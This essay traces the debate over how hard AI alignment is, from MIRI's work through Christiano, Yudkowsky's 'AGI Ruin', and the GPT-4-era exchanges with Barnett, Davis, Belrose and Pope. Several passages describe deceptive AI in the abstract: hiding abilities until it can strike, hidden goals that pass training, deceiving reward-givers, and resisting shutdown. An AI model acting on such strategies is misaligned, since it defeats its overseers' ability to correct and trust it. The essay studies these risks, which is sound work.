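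One part-time project is weak evidence that prosaic alignment is infeasible. Christiano held that an early failure is little evidence of a problem's difficulty unless it produces a proof that no solution exists. MIRI's group had also looked mainly for theory, which Taylor said was her personal preference, and the problems had turned out not to suit a theoretical approach. Experiments might have taught the group more, but in 2016 no AI system was general enough to show whether learning from human examples would give a machine anything like human values.

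## 2017–2022: nearer dates and a split over difficulty

In August 2016 MIRI still planned to divide its time between agent foundations and its new machine-learning agenda. Eight months later its senior staff had decided that AGI was more likely to arrive early than they had thought. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they noted that money and talented people were moving into AI, that leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and that research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profit. They also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

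Within a few months AlphaGo went from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. MIRI's staff saw no large conceptual advance behind this, and were struck by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when DeepMind ran them with a great deal of computing power. They lowered their estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other fields. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, more of the remaining work now looked like grind rather than insight.

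MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, but on average they thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by then. They also concluded, as Christiano had some months before, that an early AGI would probably share features with the machine learning of the day.

MIRI's own record on that kind of AI was poor. Its director, Nate Soares, predicted each year's progress and then rated it on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the machine-learning agenda fell into two categories, "error tolerance" and "value specification". For error tolerance, he predicted a 3 for both 2015 and 2016 and gave a 1 both times. For value specification, he predicted a 3 for 2016 and gave a 2. He expected a 1 for each in 2017. The theory of reasoning about unproved mathematics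 and related questions earned a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Soares was rating his own institute, but he was moving his date for AGI earlier while MIRI was getting its weakest results on the problems that an early AGI would make urgent.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced an essay by Yudkowsky, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He warned that people who wait to act until the danger is obvious will, at best, act too late to help much.

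### Forecasting from computing power

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported scaling laws for language models, regularities of the kind that Anthropic later cited in its own forecast. Later that year the company presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could often do a task, such as translating a sentence, without having been trained specifically for it.

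These results made it more plausible that known methods could lead to AGI, and that forecasters could estimate its date from the growth in scale. They did not show that the trend would continue to AGI, since a model can get better at predicting text without becoming able to do research.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. One estimate started from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, another from all the computation in the course of evolution, and others from the way neural networks improve with size. She then compared these estimates with projections of the falling price of computation, the improvement of algorithms and the growth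 in what companies would spend, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that training the AI would take a million times as much computation as the largest training run so far, which is about twenty doublings. Suppose also that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount needed just as often, and spending on the largest run doubles every five years. Together these contribute 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 doubling a year, so somebody could afford the training run in about twenty years.

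The answer depends heavily on the rates. If better algorithms halve the amount needed every year, the total is 1.6 doublings a year and the training run is only twelve and a half years away.

In December 2021 Yudkowsky criticised forecasts based on comparisons with biology. A machine does not have to use computation in the way a brain does, so he thought the amount a brain uses was little help in predicting when people would find a method that works. Such forecasts also had a bad record, and Moravec's date of 2010 had already passed. This is a good objection to treating any one estimate as correct, but a weaker one to using the comparison as a rough upper limit, because a method with far more computation available than a brain uses does not have to be as efficient as a brain.

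By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In two years the expected date had gone from thirty years away to eighteen.

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning project, had made a different complaint in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), arguing that the popularity of short timelines is poor evidence for them because saying that AGI is near attracts money and attention. Three of the four reasons that MIRI listed in 2017 are open to this objection, since funding, ambitious goals and profits would also rise in a field that was merely fashionable. AlphaGo's results are less open to it, because being fashionable doesn't help a program win at Go. An incentive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, so even those who accept Taylor's point still have to look at what the systems can do.

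Cotra's method has no term for how hard it is to align an AI, so optimists and pessimists about alignment could use the same figures.

### MIRI tries to replace gradient descent

MIRI's researchers still thought that the difficulty depended on the method. In a talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares applied their usual test of asking what they could do with unlimited computing power. He said he could write a program that powerfully reshaped the future in some direction, if the direction didn't matter, but not one that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He concluded that people were less confused about making AI capable than about directing it. He wanted alignment research to start early enough to influence which kind of system people built.

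MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described an attempt to find such a direction. Researchers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an entirely new foundation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It expected an AGI built on principles similar to those of current systems to be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made current systems much more robust.

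Soares's argument for this relied on evolution, which produced human intelligence without any understanding of what it was doing. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but the brains it produced pursue other things that once went along with spreading genes, so people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He feared that researchers could reach AGI in the same way, by applying a huge amount of gradient descent, and get a system whose internal goals were very different from the ones they had trained it for. They could do this without a clear idea of what "optimisation" or "aiming" an AI means, and he admitted that he did not have one himself.

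MIRI's older work had relied on mathematics, but in its new work researchers used software to test their intuitions. They did not expect to match the efficiency of existing machine learning. They wanted to become less confused and then pass on their understanding to whoever was about to build AGI. MIRI had already stopped publishing some of its work in 2017, partly for fear that it would bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment. Soares wrote that "haste is essential", though he was quite uncertain about the deadline.

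The plan therefore required MIRI to find the new foundation before others built AGI by scaling up neural networks, and then to persuade those builders to use what it had learned. Early success with scaling made it harder to finish in time and to persuade the builders, even if the research went as hoped.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the field was too difficult or the theory behind it was wrong. They gave it up partly because they were moving too slowly, given when AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. If they had expected AGI to take forty years, the same progress might have justified carrying on.

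MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic about their own approach and remained quite pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. The institute still allowed other work, and one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, spent much of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for using methods similar to existing ones to make advanced AI safe.

The failure is hard to weigh as evidence of difficulty. A small team worked on the problem for about three years and kept most of the details private, so outsiders could not judge whether the problem was too hard or the attempt was flawed.

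### How the same news moves two people differently

MIRI believed that people can safely build only an AI they understand. For anyone who agreed, each success of deep learning brought AI's expected arrival date nearer and made alignment look harder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks alignment has a 0.95 chance of being hard if AGI comes from opaque networks and a 0.5 chance if it comes from a design that people understand. After a result like GPT-3, they raise their probability that AGI will come from opaque networks from 0.4 to 0.8. Their overall probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.68 to 0.86. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 in both cases stays at 0.6, even if they bring their expected arrival date forward by as much as the first person does.

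The shorter deadline raises the risk for both of them, however hard they think alignment is. Christiano already expected to work on systems like these, so a language model that did well surprised him less about the kind of AI he would have to align.

### Christiano's reasons for hope

Speaking to AI Impacts in August 2019, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, a figure he called "kind of a random number". It covered only cases in which people tried to build an AI that did what they wanted and got one that was not even trying to do so. He too thought the loss would be higher if AI came soon, but he put the danger well below MIRI's estimate.

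He reached a low figure by imagining a series of "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a player's last chances to escape harm. There might be no real problem. If there was one, people might cope with it as they went along or solve it on paper in advance, and he gave the second of these at least a one-in-three chance. If they didn't solve it, they might decide not to build the dangerous systems. If each of four safeguards had an independent 60% chance of failing, all four would fail only about 13% of the time. Christiano pointed out that the failures are not independent, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to be too incompetent to hold back. This makes the true figure higher than 13%.

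He doubted some common arguments for pessimism, including the claim that safe AI is a tiny target in the vast space of possible programs. He replied that programs that do your taxes are also a tiny target in that space, yet people manage to write them, so pessimists have to show that safety is especially hard to select for. As in 2016, he expected a clearly stated problem to be either solvable or provably impossible, and he added that few solvable problems need a huge amount of effort. He put the odds that there was a non-trivial alignment problem at about two to one.

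If he learned that prosaic AGI was impossible to align, he would still be somewhat less pessimistic than MIRI, because people might not build something they knew would kill them. The difference would depend on whether the evidence could convince other people. If the evidence could never be better than what MIRI already had, he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI.

In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would let people do most things much faster, about 25% within twenty years, and about 50% within forty. On these figures Christiano, the person most associated with prosaic AGI, expected a longer wait for this speedup than Cotra did for transformative AI, though the two thresholds are not quite the same.

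He thought the last stage, from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete, would probably take only one to five years. The cost of running a given AI system was halving roughly every year. This matters little while AI does a small part of the work, but once AI systems can replace researchers and other workers, halving the cost is more like doubling the workforce. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the same transition taking just a month.

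Christiano did not think a change that took years would necessarily be safe. He pictured a society in which AI systems do nearly all the work and people gradually lose track of what is happening, like a very rich person whose subordinates somehow never carry out instructions. But a few years with increasingly capable systems would let people practise on weaker ones and get useful work out of them, while a month would leave time for very little of either.

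### The discussions of late 2021

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions in writing with several researchers who were more hopeful than he was, including Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. MIRI published the exchanges as a series.

Ngo suggested that people might use AI systems of limited power to do better alignment research, or build a general AI that proposed plans but never carried them out. Yudkowsky answered that alignment research good enough to make a difference required abilities that were already dangerous. He thought an AI that only wrote plans was hardly better. If people carried out a plan that was powerful enough to save the world but too complicated for them to check, a flaw in its aim could kill them without the AI ever acting.

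Shah agreed that high-impact plans need reasoning about consequences, and that such reasoning is frightening if it serves a bad goal. But he was more hopeful, because measures like Ngo's do not have to work at every level of intelligence and might hold until AI was capable enough to remove the danger for good. He also thought there was a real chance that an AI's goals would turn out good enough without much effort. He expected AI to move gradually from many shallow rules of thumb to deeper planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

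They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Ngo wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism, planning backwards from a desired result, was precise enough to apply to real systems. Since Yudkowsky found the idea hard to explain in full, Ngo asked for predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that Newton's theory of gravity had predicted a new planet, but that other ideas, such as probability theory, organise people's thinking without making predictions of that kind. Ngo accepted the distinction but thought people can easily apply an abstract idea to the wrong cases without noticing, for example by extending evolutionary theory from biology to culture.

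Yudkowsky complained that hopeful people described a helpful AI too abstractly. He thought this let them imagine it designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it was, and giving a hint to a mathematician when asked how safe it was.

### *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky set out his case in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list that he called poorly organised and published after several failed attempts at a better one. He would count any outcome with survivors as a success and was not asking for perfect alignment. He did not think the problem was impossible. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

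He claimed that people are not on course to find those ideas in time and apply them correctly on the first attempt that matters. They can learn from weak systems, but once a system is able to kill everyone, a mistake leaves nobody to try again. There is a deadline because computing hardware and published algorithms are spreading. He expected about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thought that a deadline with unlimited safe attempts, or a single attempt with unlimited time, would already be a grave threat by historical standards.

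Much of what he called difficulty is therefore not difficulty in the sense of the total work alignment requires. With a slower race or a recoverable first mistake, the same technical problem would look much less deadly to him. But the list also contained technical arguments, and several of them were specifically about neural networks:

- Trainers have to work with an AI that is too weak to hurt them, so its good behaviour has to carry over to a far more capable system in circumstances it has never met.
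- Training judges what a network does. Nobody knew a general way to use it to put a particular goal inside the network, or to check that one was there.
- A reward comes from human judgements or sensors, so a capable AI can also earn it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it.
- If trainers penalise a network whenever a detector finds a bad thought, they partly teach it to have better thoughts and partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

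Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. If an AI has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. If it has a goal that merely happens to produce good behaviour during training, there is no failure for training to correct. In the same way, people's intelligence got them to the Moon, but they stopped trying to spread their genes.

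These arguments depend on the paradigm to different degrees. Yudkowsky limited the claim about putting goals inside a network to current methods, but thought any AI would involve some version of the leap from safe to dangerous conditions, because nobody would do the alignment work on a live, unaligned superintelligence. He also counted MIRI's failure to design an agent that lets people shut it down as evidence that the underlying problem was hard. Someone who expected a new, more transparent paradigm would have reason to be more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but would still face some of the problems on his list.

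It gives GPT-3 as an example of opacity. He wrote that nobody knew what the model was thinking because its workings were a mass of numbers, and that its concepts were probably too alien for people to understand anyway.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano, who was also worried about the dangers of AI, answered within the month. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) begins with nineteen points of agreement. He accepted that AI systems might seize power abruptly, that catastrophically dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there might be no "fire alarm" beforehand. He also accepted that no physical reward mechanism would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise.

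He also set out twenty-seven disagreements, mostly without full arguments. The most consequential concerned the first critical try. He agreed that people must get alignment right when it matters, but thought Yudkowsky often slid from this to the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding networks that researchers could not yet meet. But he thought companies could sell valuable products without solving alignment, so experience would not force them to solve it. This made the institutional problem much harder but had less effect on the scientific one.

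He did not expect the leap that Yudkowsky feared, because trainers would keep training AI systems as they gradually became more intelligent. He also did not expect an AI to hide its abilities until it could strike. Trainers constantly select for systems that do impressive things, so a system that held back would tend to lose out to one that did not. He expected people to have AIs that could do slightly less impressive things before anyone had one that could invent molecular machines.

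This gradual path also makes it possible for AI to help with alignment. Christiano thought AI systems would soon be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He conceded that this does not solve the problem, since it isn't obvious that AI systems will solve alignment if people can't. But it undermines the argument that AI would improve itself past the point of danger before anyone could use it, because the same systems would speed up both kinds of research.

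Yudkowsky thought people could not safely use research from an AI smarter than themselves, because they would be unable to check it. Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. His argument is weaker for plans whose faults would appear only once AI systems were powerful than for work whose mistakes show up in tests. Christiano accepted that people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

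He rejected natural selection as a model of training and preferred animal breeding, because trainers can deliberately shape what they produce. He thought humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would probably stay friendly across the whole existing range of human behaviour. The breeding might well break down, but only far beyond human ability. Nobody has run such an experiment, and Rohin Shah, who agreed with most of the reply, was quite unsure what it would show.

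Christiano did not see MIRI's failures as strong evidence that alignment was difficult. He thought the world had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields solve routinely. In his view, people mostly did not know how hard alignment was. It might be very hard, and they might fail even if it was easy.

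Language models gave Christiano some hope. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI probably couldn't be trained by imitating human words, because most human thinking never appears in them. Christiano found this plausible, but he thought the previous five years of progress were significant evidence that imitating human thought might still be competitive when transformative AI arrived. He put the chance at perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky thought nobody could read GPT-3's thinking, while Christiano saw the model as progress towards training AI on reasoning that people can follow.

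One commenter on Christiano's reply had lowered his estimate of the difficulty of alignment after reading Yudkowsky's list, because he had expected Yudkowsky to make a strong case and found no new kind of obstacle in it. Another had privately written a list of disagreements that largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private, and urged anyone who thought they had solutions to speak up.

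### What could have told them apart

In 2019 Christiano had named some observations that would change his mind about how hard alignment is. He wanted to see whether, despite modest efforts to prevent it, AI systems would pretend to be good so they could turn on people later. He also wanted to see how they behaved in unfamiliar situations, and whether they learned things that a simple overseer did not know and used them to get approval for bad results.

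By 2022 much of the dispute was about the pace of progress. Christiano offered to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would support Yudkowsky's intuitions. He argued that if twenty years had confirmed Yudkowsky's way of thinking, it should help Yudkowsky predict better than people who did not share it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would have lost many bets to people like Christiano over the previous ten years if he had made concrete ones. But Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were about what happens after AI becomes very capable, so the years before that could not easily refute them.

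Events have since partly tested the two men's forecasts of the pace. In the 2026 discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter put Christiano slightly ahead, but believed that he had lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, defined as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that Christiano had moved towards expecting a faster takeoff.

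Another participant argued that no sudden jump had come, even though companies already relied heavily on AI for AI research, and that trainers only needed to carry their methods from each model to the next. A critic replied that the lack of a jump was unsurprising because people were still closely involved in that research. The critic added that small steps would not help if a model became able to work against its trainers before they had updated their defences.

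## 2022–2024: what language models changed about views of difficulty

When Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged their lists in the summer of 2022, few people outside the field had used a language model. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. Millions of people could now talk to an AI that followed ordinary instructions and usually gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some researchers took this behavior as evidence that alignment was easier than MIRI had claimed, but MIRI's staff disagreed.

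### Neither agent, genie nor oracle

In the 2010s, people who wrote about AI risk mostly discussed three designs, which the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Janus' Simulators* (2023). An agent pursues a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie carries out an order, such as writing an angry letter to the coal industry, and waits for the next one. An oracle answers questions. In September 2022 a writer using the name Janus argued that language models are none of these.

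A language model learns by giving a probability to each word that might come next. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, so the penalty is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 0.11 if p was 0.9. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. Engineers choose the passages beforehand, so the model cannot lower its penalty by steering a text towards something easier to predict. It has to continue both a villain's speech and a doctor's advice. Janus therefore thought of the model as a simulator, which can produce characters with goals it does not have itself.

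MIRI had pictured an AI acquiring its goals before its knowledge of people, and language models reversed that order. The robot with the cauldron has a goal from the start, and its makers have to put everything they care about into that goal. A language model learns a lot about what people care about before anyone gives it a task, because it needs this knowledge to predict what a nurse, a judge or an angry customer will write. Its developers can then use people's ratings to train it to play a helpful assistant. They can also get it to work through a problem in words that people can read.

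People disagreed about how reassuring this was. One commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a 2023 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, saw no evidence that GPT-4 contained an agent with its own aims. In the commenter's view, GPT-4 was much more intelligent than GPT-2, but the extra intelligence seemed to go straight into predicting text. The commenter saw no reason to expect still larger models to become the goal-seeking agents of the older theory.

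Another commenter replied with a puzzle in which somebody makes up a password, publishes a scrambled version that nobody knows how to unscramble, and asks for the original. A person could try billions of passwords by computer or offer the puzzle's creator five dollars for the answer, but a language model that has to answer at once can do neither. The commenter concluded that ordinary human intelligence includes the ability to take such actions, so text prediction alone would not reach human level and people would build something more agent-like.

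In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The argument that a predictor has no aims of its own applies best to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and less well to a model that has since gone through a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* in October 2023. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values. His claim was about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of finding a function that people can use to tell how good or bad any outcome is. Solving it takes more than an AI that understands human values, but does not require an AI that cares about them.

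An AI that understood human values perfectly might still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 did answer questions about them, and Barnett thought its judgements were approaching those of an average person. It also generally did what he meant, not just what he literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to show such a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as an adequate "human value function". He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon be about as reliable as people at judging outcomes.

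Barnett contrasted this with Yudkowsky's story about a machine that grants wishes. Somebody whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine throws her out of the building. The wish didn't specify that she should survive unharmed, among many other things. Yudkowsky wrote that a person's judgements could be described in full, but only at length. Barnett took this to mean that the hard part was getting all those judgements into the wish. If so, a model that could supply most of them on request had made a real part of the problem easier.

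He suspected that MIRI had overestimated the problem because it expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late for that ability to help with alignment. In 2010 Yudkowsky had quoted with approval someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger of MIRI admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. Other readers pointed out that the 2010 remark was about how soon AI that understood language would be able to control the Earth's destiny, not about alignment.

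### MIRI's reply

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky said he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers, and that MIRI talked about the complexity of values because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can describe that target perfectly.

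Bensinger argued, much as Yudkowsky had in *AGI Ruin*, that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad goals. An AI that reasons badly about psychology will probably also reason badly about economics or chemistry, but one that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at astronomy.

One commenter objected that trainers decide what gets penalised, so if half of a model's training examples reward it for treating people well, bad behaviour is penalised as much as a false belief. Bensinger replied with a hypothetical AI whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds. If it actually wanted to calculate digits of pi, but believed that making diamonds for now would let it calculate more of them, it would behave just like an AI that wanted diamonds. Trainers therefore couldn't distinguish the two by rewarding behaviour. The commenter answered that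 feedback becomes finer as training goes on, and that trainers control all of it.

Bensinger's example shows that an AI can behave well in training without having good motives, but not how often training would produce the AI that wants digits of pi. That AI would need an unrelated goal, an understanding of its situation and a long-term plan. Davis later took up this point in *The Standard Analogy*, another dialogue. Its optimistic character complains that pessimists seem unwilling to accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any proposal, although training does this all the time.

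Another exchange was about how a value function helps if the AI doesn't already care about it. A reader summed up Barnett's view as the claim that people could now give an AI the very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. A MIRI supporter replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because the person on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about its decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and use the same knowledge.

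Yudkowsky also called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque. He considered the central role of language models in AI a small update in favour, because researchers might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of the AI's thinking. MIRI had already started its Visible Thoughts Project for this reason. He wanted a superintelligence to have properties such as a willingness to accept correction, rather than to act on a model's predictions of what people say about morality. He thought the model's training text could not supply these properties because people do not have those values. Another commenter replied that people write about such properties, so a model learns the concepts anyway.

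### What the older texts support

Both sides can find support in what MIRI wrote before language models. MIRI warned in its technical agenda that a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily pursue them, just as people do not give up contraception when they learn what natural selection "intended" sex for. Years earlier, Bensinger had written an essay about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. These texts support MIRI's claim that it always treated getting an AI to care about human intentions as a separate problem from getting it to understand them.

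The same agenda states that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. A page about value identification on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, calls the complexity of value a central foreseen difficulty. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his 2017 talk at Google he said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for an AI to learn values and connecting the AI's search to the result. Barnett was therefore right that MIRI had expected trouble with both parts.

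But a function that works for conversation may not work for MIRI's purpose. MIRI worried about a powerful search that finds whatever scores highest, including strange outcomes that no person has ever had to judge, and people had tested GPT-4 mostly on ordinary questions. Barnett replied that MIRI's essays had only ever required the judgements an ordinary person would make. The story of the burning building supports him, but it doesn't settle whether those judgements would be safe to maximise.

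How much GPT-4 should reduce someone's pessimism depends on how hard they thought it was to make an AI care. Suppose success requires both an adequate value function and an AI that cares about it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that two people agree GPT-4 raises the chance of the first from 0.5 to 0.9. If one of them gives the second a chance of 0.1, their estimate of the chance of success should rise from 5% to 9%, and they will still expect failure. If the other gives it 0.8, their estimate should rise from 40% to 72%.

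A year later, Barnett said he had worded the essay carelessly and should not have framed it as a response to MIRI. He restated his point as one about AI safety theorists in general. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected builders to give an AI a specific goal, which it would then follow to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually act on what a user means, so for current systems that worry was misplaced. This version is easier to defend because it concerns one way for AI to go wrong and leaves open whether a more capable system might understand its instructions but have other aims.

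### Davis's dialogue

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) took the argument further through a debate between two characters. Doomimir, the pessimist, thinks humanity has made no progress on alignment. Simplicia, the optimist, presents a conversation in which GPT-4 agrees to let her shut it down and change its goals. Doomimir calls this role-play, since the model would also claim to be a cat if told to. Simplicia answers that a simulation of an agent is an agent. People had already connected language models to robots, so that a remark about a spill could produce a plan to fetch a sponge.

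A commenter pointed out that Simplicia had only asked GPT-4 whether it minded being shut down, and nobody had tried to shut it down. The commenter suggested giving a language model a goal and the means to act, running it for a while, then inserting a note that the user was about to switch it off. If the model planned to allow this and carried out the plan, that would be some evidence that it didn't mind. Another commenter proposed telling a model to run a command that it believed would permanently delete it.

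Simplicia's best evidence comes from a small experiment. Researchers trained a network on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums in "clock arithmetic" with 59 numbers, where the count returns to 0 after 58. A vast number of functions fit those sums and give wrong answers to the rest, but the network learned a method that also worked on the sums it hadn't seen. *Magical Categories* had left open whether an artificial learner's bias would pick out the concept people meant, and in this experiment it did.

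Clock arithmetic follows one simple rule, though, and the unseen sums were the same kind as those in training. Human wishes are more complicated, and an AI with great power would face situations unlike any in its training. Doomimir compares the model to a captured alien that learns to act in a play. The director can't tell from the alien's perfect delivery of an obedient character's lines whether it plans to rebel after the show. Simplicia objects that the alien had its own drives before anyone caught it, whereas the network starts with none and gets everything from training.

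They also disagree about the comparison with evolution. Doomimir repeats that natural selection optimised people for spreading their genes, yet people use condoms. Simplicia replies that people ate, had sex, made friends and told stories both before and after civilisation, so their behaviour carried over rather well. Simplicia adds that AI developers choose the training data as well as the method, so they can aim for particular behaviour. Doomimir answers that the human result looks good only to someone who already likes what people do, and that an AI might satisfy its own odd drives in ways people would find horrible. Simplicia agrees that this could happen.

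The later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds an argument about timing. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean early, so those concepts can shape their motives as they form. The essay accepts that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that learning the concept early makes this less likely.

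Doomimir asks whether Simplicia would hand over the future to something that behaved well in training and hope for the best. After a few seconds, she says yes. Earlier she had claimed only that aligning this kind of AI was not obviously doomed. Davis gives neither of them a method for judging how likely a hidden motive is, which they would need to settle their disagreement.

### "AI is easy to control"

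Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further than Simplicia. In *AI is easy to control*, from late 2023, they argued that people would probably be able to control AI, and that even if an AI thought too fast for anyone to supervise it directly, it would be easy to give it human values. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and called it a tail risk. Earlier that year, Pope had estimated the chance of doom at about 5%.

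Belrose and Pope's main argument was that engineers can use gradient descent to adjust every connection in a neural network until it behaves well, which nobody can do to a person's brain. They called AI systems "white boxes" for this reason. They pointed out that evolution aligns people fairly reliably with things like caring for family, even though the brain's reward system is much cruder than gradient descent. In their view, a secret plot would use parts of the network that training could use better, so gradient descent would tend to dismantle it. They also argued that values are simple compared with science and technology, since nearly everyone in a society learns them young, and so an AI would learn them before it became dangerous.

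Soares, who only skimmed the essay, replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a network's numbers and understanding what they do. He thought research on reading networks was slow but would probably succeed eventually, and he expected people to learn from it how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it. He also objected that people could not retrain and try again if a failed attempt killed them.

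Soares's first point doesn't refute Belrose and Pope, because gradient descent can change a network that nobody understands, but the point does matter for checking the result. Training removes a hidden aim only if the aim worsens the behaviour that trainers measure, and Bensinger's AI with its digits of pi was designed so that its hidden aim didn't. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes the related objection that training with human ratings produces systems whose answers people approve of, but people might not approve of the systems themselves if they understood them.

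Byrnes (2023) replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that he was much more pessimistic. He would have been pessimistic about the outcome even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because someone would still have to use it. He also doubted the comparison with the brain, arguing that its reward system does not remove hidden aims in the way Belrose and Pope expected of gradient descent, since a person can keep a secret desire for years.

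Byrnes expected powerful AI to come from a different method, so he asked whether everyone could agree in advance to disown the essay if that happened. Belrose denied that her arguments needed anything like a language model, and thought they applied wherever people aligned an AI by directly optimising its internals. Even without that, she thought people would find it easier to align an AI than one another, because they can run many controlled experiments on an AI. Her optimism therefore depends more on the training method than on what the system learns from, and a new paradigm would weaken it only if it gave engineers less access to the system.

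Other critics accepted that current methods might control AI of roughly human ability and get a lot of useful work out of it, including safety research. In a comment on Byrnes's reply, one of them objected that nobody had offered a concrete plan for getting from there to much more capable systems. The commenter thought an estimate of risk below 1% was not justified without such a plan. This objection to their confidence seems right to me. Belrose and Pope gave reasons to expect success, but putting the risk below 1% requires ruling out almost every way those reasons could fail.

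### Leike's reasons for optimism

Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and had proposed the 2018 approach of training AI on a model of users' intentions. In December 2022 he published his reasons for optimism about the company's plan. A few years earlier, he wrote, the likely path to AGI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games. He thought, as Forethought later did, that language models gave their trainers a much better starting point, because they already contained a lot of information about human values. People could also instruct them in ordinary language.

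Leike also wanted to build an AI just capable and aligned enough to do alignment research better and faster than people, and then let it work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. People would have to check its research, but he thought checking work is generally easier than producing it. Christiano had made the same point to Yudkowsky that summer.

Leike could point to some results. In early 2022 OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the training had aimed at this kind of preference, so the result shows that people can train a model to give answers they like. It doesn't show that they would notice a subtle mistake in alignment research, which Leike's plan requires.

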